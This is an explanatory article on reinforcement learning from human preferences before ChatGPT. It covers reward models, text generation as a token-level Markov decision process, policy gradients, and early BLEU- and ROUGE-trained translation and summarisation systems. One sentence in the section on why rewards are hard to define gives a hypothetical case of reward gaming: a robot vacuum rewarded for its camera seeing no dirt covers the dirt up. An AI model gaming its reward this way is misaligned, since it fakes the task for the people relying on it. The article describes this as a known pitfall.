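# Reinforcement learning from human preferences in language processing before ChatGPT, and text generation as a Markov decision process

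## What are language models, reinforcement learning and learning from preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a computer system using people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a goal fixed in advance. It became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. By then, researchers in dialogue, machine translation and summarisation had spent years training language systems on people's ratings and comparisons. Their work combined two older fields, the statistical modelling of text and reinforcement learning, which is the study of how machines can learn by trial and error.

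### Language models and reference texts

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A common word such as "meeting" is usually a single token, while a rare one may be split into several. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks a special token that marks the end.

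The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication. Let x be the input (a question, a sentence to translate, an article to summarise) and let y₁, y₂, …, yₙ be the tokens of the text that the model writes in reply. Then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

This is the chain rule of probability, which is exact. Suppose a system has to translate the German sentence "Das Treffen fällt aus", and a human translator wrote "The meeting is off". If the model gives "The" a probability of 0.9, then "meeting" 0.8, "is" 0.5 and "off" 0.1, the whole translation has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.036 (leaving the end marker aside). If "cancelled" had a probability of 0.6 in the last position, "The meeting is cancelled" would have a probability of 0.216.

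The usual way to train such a system is maximum likelihood. The trainers collect reference texts, which are translations or summaries written by people, and adjust the model's parameters to make these texts as probable as possible. They do this by minimising a loss, the sum of −log p over all the tokens of the references, where p is the probability the model gives a token based on the reference tokens before it. In the example the loss is −log 0.036, or about 3.3, and most of it comes from the word "off". Training therefore raises the probability of "off" and lowers that of every other word in that position, including "cancelled", which is just as good a translation. The method teaches a system to imitate its references but doesn't measure how good a different text would be.

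Researchers had automatic measures for finished texts. BLEU, the usual score for translation, calculates the proportions of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in a system's output that also occur in a reference translation. It combines the four proportions into one number, which is lowered if the output is shorter than the reference. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, also counts shared words and word sequences, but was designed chiefly to measure how much of the reference summary appears in the system's summary. Its common versions compare single words (ROUGE-1), pairs of words (ROUGE-2) or the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order (ROUGE-L).

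Both scores take little compute, but they don't measure meaning. If the reference is "The meeting is off", each gives the same score to "The meeting is cancelled" and "The meeting is on".

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a learner, or agent, without reference answers. The agent tries actions, receives numbers that measure how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher numbers.

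A robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. Its state is everything that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, how much charge its battery has, and which patches of floor are still dirty. An action is a move the robot can make, such as driving forward or returning to the dock. The transition is the resulting change of state, which may be partly random, since the wheels may grip or slip at the edge of a rug. The reward is a number the robot receives after an action, such as 1 for each patch cleaned. The policy, written π(a | s), is the rule the robot uses to pick an action a in each state s, and it can give each action a probability instead of always picking the same one. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a run to its end.

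The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with a discount on the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps later counts as 0.81. The value function V(s) is the average return a policy earns from state s onwards. Suppose one dirty patch remains, directly in front of the robot, and an attempt to drive onto it succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. Then V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives V ≈ 0.98. V appears on both sides because a failed attempt leaves the robot in the same state one step later. An equation like this, which expresses a state's value in terms of the values of the states that can follow it, is called a Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

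A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards, a discount factor and a rule for where runs begin. "Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, the earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. Whether this condition holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the vacuum cleaner's state left out the battery level, the history would help, because a robot that has driven for an hour is more likely to stop than one that has just left the dock.

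In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the terms "reward" and "reinforcement" to the psychology of animal learning, and the Markov decision process (MDP) and the Bellman equation to optimal control theory. Engineers working on optimal control had clear definitions of success, such as using the least energy. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick regard the move from such problems to language, where notions of value are much vaguer, as the main source of risk in learning human preferences for language models.

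Some methods estimate values and then choose actions that lead to high values. Others adjust the policy directly. For example, a policy gradient method samples outputs and raises or lowers their probability in proportion to their reward. With either approach, if the reward comes only at the end of a long run, the learner has to work out which of its many actions led to it. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

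The difficulty disappears if there is only one action. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context, makes a single choice and finds out how good that choice was, but not how good the others would have been. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine.) For example, a vacuum cleaner might look at the floor each morning, pick one cleaning programme and get a mark out of ten in the evening. This is a contextual bandit provided that today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's floor.

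### Why learn from comparisons?

All of this requires a reward that someone has to define. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists four reasons why that is hard. First, the learner may collect the reward without doing the job. For example, a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no more dirt may cover the dirt up. Second, the reward often has to both define the goal and guide the learner towards it, which are difficult to balance. Third, some outcomes call for an infinitely bad reward, which standard algorithms can't handle, so the designer has to make up a finite one. Fourth, when goals conflict, the designer has to specify how much each counts against the others, which nobody may know.

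A simulated cancer treatment illustrates both of the last two problems. An earlier study had set the reward for a patient's death at −60. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues called this "a rather arbitrary number" and pointed out that the full reward required four thresholds and eight utility scores, which by the earlier study's own account strongly influenced its results.

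One could instead ask an expert for demonstrations and infer the reward from them, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this works only where good demonstrations exist, that the learner struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. A person can compare two attempts without a formula or the skill to do the task. Most people can say which of two summaries is clearer, including many who would write a poor one themselves.

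Preference-based reinforcement learning infers its goal from such comparisons instead of taking numerical rewards as given. Kaufmann and colleagues credit two groups, neither of which worked on language, with introducing it independently in 2011. Both groups presented their work at the same machine learning conference in Athens.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, had swarms of small robots in mind, for which good simulators are hard to build and an expert can hardly act out what a single robot should do. Their method repeats four steps:

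1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The expert ranks it against the earlier ones.
3. The program fits a scoring function to the ranking.
4. The program generates new policies, and picks the next one to demonstrate for its estimated score and its novelty.

In a maze task, the robot reached the target after 39 demonstrations on average, against 140 when the search relied on the expert's rankings alone, without a fitted score. When two robots had to explore an arena together, the method needed about a tenth as many demonstrations. The scoring function reduced the number by filtering out unpromising policies before the expert saw them. However, the robots were simulated, and the "expert" was a fixed rule in both tasks. In the maze, the rule chose the policy that brought the robot closer to the target or got it there earlier, and in the arena it chose the policy under which the two robots explored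 more patches of floor while close to each other. The figures therefore measure how many judgements the method needs from a consistent judge, not how well it works with people, who tire and contradict themselves.

Cheng and colleagues compared single actions instead of whole policies. They asked whether, in state s, it is better to take action a or action b and then follow the current policy. They modified an existing algorithm that learned from a state only if one action was clearly better than all the others. Their version learned from every clear difference between two actions, even if both were poor. They tested both algorithms on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car out of a valley. As the number of available actions increased from 3 to 17, the older algorithm's best success rate fell, while the new one's stayed roughly constant.

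For the cancer simulation, they dropped the −60. One treatment counted as better than another if the patient survived only under the first, or if the patient survived under both and the first was no worse on either tumour size or toxicity. If one treatment left a smaller tumour and the other caused less toxicity, the method ranked neither above the other. Here too, all the comparisons came from a simulation. The policy learned from 1,000 simulated patients balanced tumour size and toxicity in a way that no random mixture of fixed doses could improve on.

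*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) restated the case for learning from preferences, arguing that an expert who can neither write a reward function nor demonstrate the target behaviour can often still rank what the robot does.

The term RLHF came later than "preference-based reinforcement learning" and at first meant the same thing. Kaufmann and colleagues now treat RLHF as the broader category, which also covers numerical ratings, corrections and comments in ordinary language. They note that usage varies and that this distinction is their own interpretation. In the broad sense, RLHF predates 2011, since earlier programs had already learned from rewards that people gave directly.

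### From comparisons to scores

Returns and values are calculated from numbers, so reinforcement learning can't use comparisons directly. Wirth and colleagues distinguish three ways to learn from comparisons. A program can search directly for a policy that fits them, learn to predict which of two behaviours the expert would prefer, or learn a function that gives each behaviour a score. With the third approach, ordinary reinforcement learning can then use the score as its reward. In work on language, a reward model is a model that predicts in this way how people would score a text.

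To fit scores to comparisons one needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If A has the score s(A) and B the score s(B), the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function σ of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

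Suppose two summaries have scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + e^−1) is about 1/1.37, or 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the first summary about 73 times in 100 and the second 27 times. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would also give 0.73, and a score on its own has no meaning until one fixes a zero point.

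The scores themselves are unknown at the start. A program finds them by minimising a loss over all the recorded comparisons:

L = −Σ log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)).

The comparison in the example adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss if the person chose the first summary, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the person chose the second. The second choice also leads to a larger correction to the two scores. Minimizing this loss is again maximum likelihood, with people's choices in place of reference texts. When a neural network computes the scores, training adjusts its parameters to reduce the same loss, and the network can then score texts that nobody has compared.

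The model allows for error by giving some probability to people picking the lower-scored text, but it requires preferences to be consistent across pairs. If people prefer A to B with a probability of 0.73, and B to C with the same probability, each pair's scores differ by about 1. The scores of A and C then differ by about 2, so the model has to predict that people prefer A to C with a probability of 0.88. It cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the three majorities are equal, the best fit gives all three texts the same score. The model also cannot represent pairs that people decline to rank, such as the treatments that Cheng and colleagues left uncompared. The scores don't show why choices differ, either. A gap of about 0.41 can come from a group that splits 60 to 40 over two summaries, or from one reader who wavers between them in the same proportion.

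## How is writing a text described as a Markov decision process, and why does the description fit?

A reward model can score a finished text, but reinforcement learning also needs states, actions and transitions. When a language model writes, each token can be treated as an action, the text so far as the state, and adding the token to the text as the transition. Researchers call this the token-level Markov decision process (MDP).

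### The parts of the process

| Part | Robot vacuum cleaner | Text generation |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position, battery charge, dirty patches | The prompt and the tokens written so far |
| Action | A move | The next token |
| Transition | Partly random, since wheels can slip | The token joins the end of the text, with certainty |
| Policy | The rule for picking moves | The language model |
| Reward | 1 for each patch | Usually 0 until the end, then a score for the whole text |
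| End of a run | A time limit, for example | An end-of-text token or a length limit |
| Discount factor | Usually below 1 | Usually 1 |

In the translation example, the start state is the prompt alone, "Das Treffen fällt aus". The policy gives "The" a probability of 0.9 and picks it, and the new state is the prompt followed by "The". After "meeting" and "is", the policy gives "cancelled" a probability of 0.6 and picks it. It then picks the end-of-text token, and a person or a reward model scores the translation. In symbols, the state before token t is sₜ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), the action is yₜ, and the next state is sₜ₊₁ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ).

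When the policy picks a token, that token always joins the text, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner may fail to move when its policy picks "drive forward". All the randomness in text generation therefore lies in the policy, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The policy also determines how long a run lasts, because it picks the token that ends it. In most other applications of reinforcement learning, the environment ends the run. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) let the end-of-text token lead to an "absorbing" state, which the process never leaves and which brings no further reward, so the same formulas cover texts of every length.

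A discount factor of 1 means that a reward counts the same however late it arrives. An endless process generally needs a lower factor to keep the return finite, but a text with a length limit doesn't, because it always ends. A lower factor would also favour short texts. With a factor of 0.99 and a final score of 1, the return from the first token is 0.99¹⁹, or 0.83, for a text of 20 tokens, and 0.99⁹⁹, or 0.37, for a text of 100. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that with a factor of 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as one of 300.

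The reward usually comes at the end because most scoring methods can only assess a complete text. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, rewarded summaries that followed from the article. They scored each summary with a classifier meant for complete, grammatical sentences, so they assigned the score to the end-of-text token and gave every other token a reward of zero.

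They also applied a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the trained model departs from the model it started as. This part of the reward does arrive token by token. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the original model gave it 0.4, the deduction is a weight times log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.04 with a weight of 0.1. If the token has become less likely, the deduction becomes a small bonus.

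Without such additions, a text's token rewards add up to its final score. Han and Hu show that the average return of the token-level process then equals the average score of whole texts, and some researchers conclude that the token-level steps are unnecessary.

### Why the Markov property holds

In the token-level process, the state consists of the prompt and all the tokens written so far, so earlier states add no information about what comes next. The current state and the new token completely determine the next state. The final score depends only on the prompt and the finished text, which are both contained in the last state and action.

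The Markov property therefore holds because of how the state is defined, and implies nothing about language. Any process can be given this property by including its whole past in the state. This would be impractical for a vacuum cleaner, which would need a record of every movement it has ever made, but it takes no extra work for text because the language model already uses the prompt and the earlier tokens as its input. The drawback is that no state occurs twice in a run, and only one sequence of tokens leads from a prompt to a given prefix (the part of the answer written so far). A learner that writes text therefore has to generalise from similar prefixes, rather than look up what happened the last time it was in the same state, as it could in a small maze.

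Older Markov models of text had far smaller states. In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov studied how vowels and consonants follow each other in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, generated imitations of English by picking each letter according to the one or two letters before it, or each word according to the previous word. Later n-gram models pick each token according to the previous n − 1 tokens. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes such a model as a Markov chain whose state is this short context. Each step adds the new token and drops the oldest.

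A chain of this kind couldn't translate. If its state is the last two words, "meeting is", it gives "cancelled" the same probability whether the German sentence was "Das Treffen fällt aus" or "Das Treffen findet statt" ("The meeting is taking place"). Text doesn't have the Markov property when the state is only the last two words, because the earlier words would improve the prediction.

Modern language models can also take only a limited number of tokens into account, called the context window. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) therefore treats both kinds of model as systems that condition on a fixed number of previous tokens. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the text of a model with a window of L tokens is Markov if the state is the last L tokens, but not if it is a single token. As long as the prompt and the answer fit into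 the window, this state contains the same information as the full prefix. In a longer text, the last L tokens are still enough to predict the next token, but perhaps not the final score, which may depend on a sentence that is no longer in the window.

A Markov chain has no actions. An MDP with a fixed policy is a Markov chain, so a trained language model generates an answer as a Markov chain. The MDP description matters during training, when the action probabilities can change.

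### Other definitions of the state

The state can also be the model's internal memory instead of the full prefix. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) used a translation system made of two recurrent neural networks, which process text word by word and store what they have processed in a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The encoder processed the source sentence, and the decoder wrote the translation, updating its hidden vector after each word. The paper used the decoder's hidden vector as the state.

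For a given source sentence, the next vector depends only on the current vector and the new word, so the transitions still have the Markov property. The reward may depend on more than the vector, because a rating can depend on every earlier word and a vector of fixed size may not preserve them all. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the expected rating of an unfinished translation as a function of the words so far, not of the vector.

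Lambert and colleagues used a partially observable MDP, in which the learner receives only an observation that may leave out part of the state. The observation is the history of tokens. They don't specify what else the state contains, but they argue elsewhere in the same work that factors outside the formal problem influence people's judgements. For example, people's preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row. If the state included these changing preferences, the text would show only part of it. Lambert and colleagues end, however, with a simpler problem, in which a whole answer is one action and the reward model scores it.

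In live conversation, every transition is certain while the model writes its own answer, but the state after that answer depends on what the user writes next. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) excludes this case and analyses only single answers that a program can check. Early dialogue researchers usually treated a whole turn as the action and the user as part of the environment.

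Yang and colleagues describe systems that shorten the state in long conversations by replacing earlier turns with a summary, deleting intermediate reasoning or storing the context as numbers instead of tokens. A shorter state saves memory and compute but may lack information that a later token or the final score depends on.

### The policy gradient for text

Training has to change the model's parameters, written θ, so that its texts score higher on average. For a prompt x, the average score is

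J(θ) = Σ p(y | x) R(x, y).

The sum runs over every possible text y, p(y | x) is the probability that the model writes it, and R(x, y) is its score. The gradient ∇J lists how fast J changes with each parameter. The score of a given text doesn't depend on the parameters, so

∇J = Σ R(x, y) ∇p(y | x).

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many texts. However, the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, which means that ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting this gives

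∇J = Σ p(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log p(y | x).

This is an average over texts, weighted by how often the model writes each one. One can therefore estimate it by sampling texts from the model, scoring them and averaging R ∇log p over the sample. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

The remaining step is to find the gradient of a trajectory's log-probability. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive it first for any MDP and then for text. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its start state, its actions and its transitions, so its logarithm is a sum:

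log p(trajectory) = log P(x) + Σ log π(yₜ | sₜ) + Σ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, yₜ).

The first term depends on where the prompts come from and the last on the environment. Neither depends on θ, so their gradients are zero. The same is true of a robot whose wheels slip with an unknown probability, which can therefore learn by this method too. For text the last term is itself zero, because every transition has a probability of 1 and log 1 = 0. This leaves

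∇log p(y | x) = Σ ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The gradient for a text is the sum of the gradients for its tokens, all of which the network can compute. This argument relies on using the prefix as the state. If the state were a hidden vector, the transitions would depend on the model's own parameters, and the last term would be harder to drop. The gradient formula of Nguyen and colleagues also uses prefixes, so it avoids this difficulty.

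Suppose a model writes three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The text has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. If its reward is 0.7 and the average reward for this prompt is 0.5, training multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the difference, 0.2, and by a small step size, then adds the result to the parameters. With a reward of 0.3, the factor would be −0.2, and the update would lower all three probabilities.

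Han and Hu prove that subtracting the average leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all texts add up to 1. The average of ∇log p over the model's own texts is Σ p ∇log p = Σ ∇p, which is the gradient of 1 and therefore zero. Multiplying it by any constant still gives zero. The subtracted number must not depend on the text the model wrote, so a common method subtracts the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. If three answers score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the averages to subtract are 0.5, 0.55 and 0.65, which gives factors of 0.2, 0.05 and −0.25.

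All three tokens in the example have the same factor, 0.2, but their probabilities don't change equally. A language model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. The log-probability of the chosen token changes with its own raw score at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This rate is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 for the three tokens, and multiplying by the factor gives 0.10, 0.12 and 0.02. The third token gets the smallest update because it was already very likely.

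Maximum likelihood training uses the same token gradients as the policy gradient, but it computes them on a reference text and weights them by 1. The policy gradient computes them on a text the model has written and weights them by a factor that depends on the score. It can therefore make a translation such as "The meeting is cancelled" more likely even if no reference contains it.

### What the description makes possible

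*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) emphasises that a language model is already a policy, since it gives a probability to every possible next token after every prefix. Training can therefore start from a model that has learned to write from ordinary text or reference translations, whereas a robot's designer has to build a policy and usually starts from one that acts almost at random. A random policy for writing text would almost never produce a grammatical sentence for people to judge.

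Sampling a trajectory requires no outside simulator either, because adding a token to the sequence simulates the transition exactly. A robot learning to drive needs a real floor or a program that imitates one, and errors in the program can teach it the wrong behaviour. In Sun and van der Schaar's comparison of tasks, transitions are also known in board games such as Go, but unknown in Atari video games and robotics. However, text generation has no built-in reward, unlike Go, whose rules determine the winner, so a measure of a helpful answer or a good summary has to come from data.

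Because a prefix is a complete state, a program can also return to it. For example, it can keep "The meeting is", sample ten different endings and compare their scores. Doing this with a real robot vacuum would require returning the robot, its battery and all the dirt to their earlier state. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) uses restarts from a prefix in training, sampling new continuations to get several answers with the same beginning.

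The score can come from almost any source, because the policy gradient requires its value but not its derivative. BLEU and ROUGE count matching words, so a tiny change in a model's parameters usually leaves the score of a sampled text unchanged or changes it abruptly. A star rating from a reader has no formula to differentiate. In both cases, the update multiplies the gradient by the score. Clay and colleagues give this as a general feature of reinforcement learning for language models.

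The token-level description also connects text to preference-based reinforcement learning, since two answers to one prompt are two trajectories from the same start state. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write the Bradley-Terry model for this case as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(sum of A's token rewards − sum of B's token rewards).

The two answers can have different lengths. If only the last token earns a reward, the sums are the scores of the two texts, and the formula is the usual one. Suppose "The meeting is cancelled" has a total reward of 1.2 and "The meeting is on" has a total of 0.2. The predicted preference for the first is 0.73, whether its 1.2 comes entirely from the end-of-text token or is spread over the words. Comparing whole texts therefore gives information about their total rewards but doesn't determine how to divide the reward among the tokens.

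### Many choices, late rewards and noisy updates

The description also shows why the learning problem is hard, since there are so many possible actions at each step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the number at 32,000 to 128,000, the size of a typical vocabulary. Sun and van der Schaar give rough figures of ten for an Atari game and a hundred for a board game.

The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, sequences of 20 words. Nguyen and colleagues use this figure to illustrate the difficulty of translation. In their setting, the system could submit only one translation for each source sentence, and it received a rating but no indication of where the mistakes were or what a better translation would look like.

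Most of the sequences are nonsense, and a trained model gives them almost no probability. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) similarly argues that grammar and meaning allow far fewer continuations of a context than the vocabulary does. But even if only ten words were plausible at each step, there would be 10²⁰ possible texts of 20 words. Starting from a good language model makes the search feasible, but it still can't cover every plausible text.

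Clay and colleagues tested how much the starting model matters by rewarding models for producing a particular line from a film, with no credit for partial matches. One model, which initially produced the line in about 3.5% of its samples, improved after a plateau of 40 training steps. A smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned it. The difference in size makes this comparison inconclusive on its own, but the researchers also changed the starting probability directly. Models first trained to produce the line learned quickly, while models first trained to avoid it failed. With a reward for partial progress, reinforcement learning could also teach behaviour that the starting model almost never showed, so the obstacle was the combination of rare success and a reward given only for success.

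Even when rewards are common, credit assignment remains difficult. Suppose the model has written "The meeting is" and continues with "off", "cancelled" or "on" with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The first two endings score 1 and the third scores 0, so the average score is 0.7. If the model picks "on", the factor for the whole text is 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, and the update also lowers the probability of "The", "meeting" and "is", even though all three were correct. With either of the other endings, the factor is 0.3. Over many samples the effects on the shared words cancel, because 0.3 × (−0.7) + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. In a small sample they don't cancel exactly, and the remainder is noise. Nguyen and colleagues report that this noise can make REINFORCE training unstable when the action space is large.

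The token-level description allows this problem to be addressed by estimating the value of each prefix. In this example, the value of "The meeting is" is 0.7. If the earlier prefixes have the same value, the first three words did not change the expected return, and only "on" receives the factor of −0.7. The advantage of an action is the expected return after it minus the value of the state before it. A separate network, the critic, can learn to estimate these values. According to Shen and colleagues, however, a critic roughly doubles the memory and compute, and its estimates can become unreliable when rewards are rare. Many current methods therefore omit the critic and apply one factor to every token of an answer.

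Longer texts make the problem worse. Clay and colleagues note that a conversation of several turns can easily involve more than 10,000 token choices, compared with 250 to 3,000 actions in well-known earlier successes of reinforcement learning in games. One alternative to a critic is to reward intermediate progress. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), a solution to a math problem receives reward as it reaches points that also occur in a reference solution. The total reward for a successful attempt rises from 0 to 1, while an unsuccessful attempt may stop receiving reward when it departs from the reference. This gives earlier feedback but requires a reference solution, which ordinary ratings and comparisons don't provide.

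### Use in 2026

The token-level MDP remains the usual formulation. According to a survey by Yang and colleagues, most current training treats raw token sequences as states and the full vocabulary as actions, with a discount factor of 1 and an end-of-text token that ends the episode. They consider this a reasonable default that works well without task-specific design. Shen and colleagues go further, calling the formulation exact for token-by-token generation because transitions are deterministic and a text's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

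Researchers now use the MDP description for purposes very different from the early work on translation and summaries. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) adopts the definition from prior work to train models that predict quantities and estimate their own confidence. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) applies it to distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's behaviour. The states, actions and transitions are the same, but there is a reward for every token, equal to the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the target model and the learning model give it. An MDP therefore doesn't require the reward to come late, although it does in many language tasks.

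Some systems change the set of actions, for instance by blocking tokens that would break the grammar of a programming language, or by choosing among compact internal codes that another network turns into words. Yang and colleagues report that researchers have tested the second approach only on models of moderate size.

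## What did reinforcement learning do for text when the reward was an automatic score?

From about 2015, researchers trained neural translation and summarisation systems with reinforcement learning, using BLEU or ROUGE scores as the reward. A program can compute these scores for any number of sampled texts, as long as each input has a reference text. The researchers hoped to correct two faults of maximum likelihood training.

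### Two faults of maximum likelihood training

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) called the first fault exposure bias. During maximum likelihood training, the model predicts each token after a prefix from the reference text. When it later generates text, it continues its own prefix, which may contain mistakes not found in the references. If a model picks a wrong token 2% of the time after a correct prefix, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 tokens is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third. After the first mistake, the model is continuing a kind of prefix it has never trained on, so further mistakes become more likely.

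The second fault is that the loss applies to single words, while researchers judge the finished text by BLEU or ROUGE. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a related problem. The loss doesn't teach the model that some imperfect translations are better than others, because the model never produces an imperfect translation during training.

An earlier remedy, called Data as Demonstrator or scheduled sampling, addressed only exposure bias. It sometimes replaced a reference word in the prefix with the model's own prediction, but still trained the model to predict the next reference word. Ranzato and colleagues gave the example of the reference "I took a long walk". If the model has already written "I took a walk", its next target is the fifth reference word, "walk", so the method trains it to write "walk" twice.

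Reinforcement learning addresses both faults. The model trains on texts it sampled itself, so its training includes its own prefixes. The policy gradient can use the score of the whole text because it doesn't need the score's derivative.

### A gradual change from likelihood to reward

Ranzato and colleagues treated a recurrent neural network as the agent, the choice of the next word as the action and the network's hidden vector as the state. The reward, either BLEU or ROUGE-2, came at the end of the text. They subtracted a baseline from each reward. This baseline was an estimate of the average reward, which a small linear model predicted from the hidden vector.

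The main obstacle was the starting policy. An untrained network hesitates between about 10,000 words at every step, while a language model trained on one of their datasets hesitated between about 50. Plain REINFORCE from a random start never converged in a reasonable time. A simple mixture of the two losses also failed without a gradual schedule. The method that worked, which they called MIXER, had three steps:

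1. Train the network by maximum likelihood on the references.
2. Let the network write the last two or three words of each text itself and train those words with the policy gradient, while the earlier words keep the likelihood loss.
3. After some time, hand over another two or three words, and repeat until the network writes the whole text.

For a headline of 15 words, handing over three words at a time takes five stages.

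They tested the method on three tasks: writing a headline from the opening sentence of a news article (about 179,000 training pairs), translating subtitles of TED talks from German into English (about 153,000 pairs), and captioning photographs. The scores in the table are on a scale of 0 to 100 and come from greedy search, in which the system always picks the most probable next word.

| Task | Score | Maximum likelihood | Data as Demonstrator | MIXER |
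|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

The comparison with Data as Demonstrator, which trains the model on its own words without a reward for the whole text, helps separate the two faults. In translation, this method produced 2.4 of the 3 points gained, so exposure bias was probably the larger problem there. For headlines, it lowered the score, and only the method with a ROUGE reward improved it.

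The gains were also specific to the reward. On headlines, a model trained on ROUGE had a BLEU score of 5.80, compared with 8.16 after maximum likelihood training and 9.32 after training on BLEU. The two scores can differ because, for example, a longer headline may contain more of the reference's word pairs while a smaller share of its own words match. Neither score measures whether a headline is true. One article reported that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical extra measures, and the MIXER headline began "greece does not take radical measures".

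### A critic that predicts the score of each token

In MIXER, one number at the end still had to teach the network about every word. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, trained a critic to estimate the return for every possible next token. This estimate, written Q(s, a), is the score the model can expect if it picks token a after prefix s and then continues as usual. The gradient is the average, over sampled texts, of

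Σₜ Σₐ Q(sₜ, a) ∇π(a | sₜ).

The inner sum covers the whole vocabulary, so the model also learns about words it didn't sample. REINFORCE replaces this sum with the single sampled word and the return that followed it.

Suppose the model has written "The meeting is", the reference ends in "off", and the policy gives "off", "cancelled" and "on" probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. A critic trained on an automatic score might predict 1 for "off" and 0.6 for the other two, because both miss the reference word. The average prediction, weighted by probability, is 0.64. The expected score changes with each word's raw score at a rate of p(Q − 0.64), where p is the word's probability and Q is the critic's prediction. This rate is 0.036 for "off", −0.024 for "cancelled" and −0.012 for "on", so one update raises the raw score of "off" and lowers the other two. The raw score of "cancelled" falls further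 than that of "on", even though "cancelled" is correct and "on" is wrong, because "cancelled" was more probable before the update.

The critic learned from a Bellman equation by reducing the difference between a token's value and the immediate reward plus the average value of the tokens that can follow it. To give the critic earlier feedback, Bahdanau and colleagues scored every prefix and used each change in the score as a reward. If three successive prefixes score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the rewards are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1, which add up to the final score of 0.4. The critic also received the reference text as input, which is possible only when a reference exists.

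The critic sometimes gave very high values to words the model almost never wrote, so the researchers added a penalty on the spread of the critic's predictions. They also used a slowly updated copy of the critic to compute the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Training failed completely without this copy.

On the TED translations, maximum likelihood reached 19.33 BLEU with greedy search, REINFORCE with a simple baseline 20.92, and the actor-critic method 21.66. Surprisingly, REINFORCE did best, at 22.24, when it used the critic's predictions only as a baseline. Bahdanau and colleagues suggested that training on sampled texts works like additional data and reduces overfitting on a small dataset, so a noisier gradient can lead to a better test score. They therefore considered this result a poor measure of the critic.

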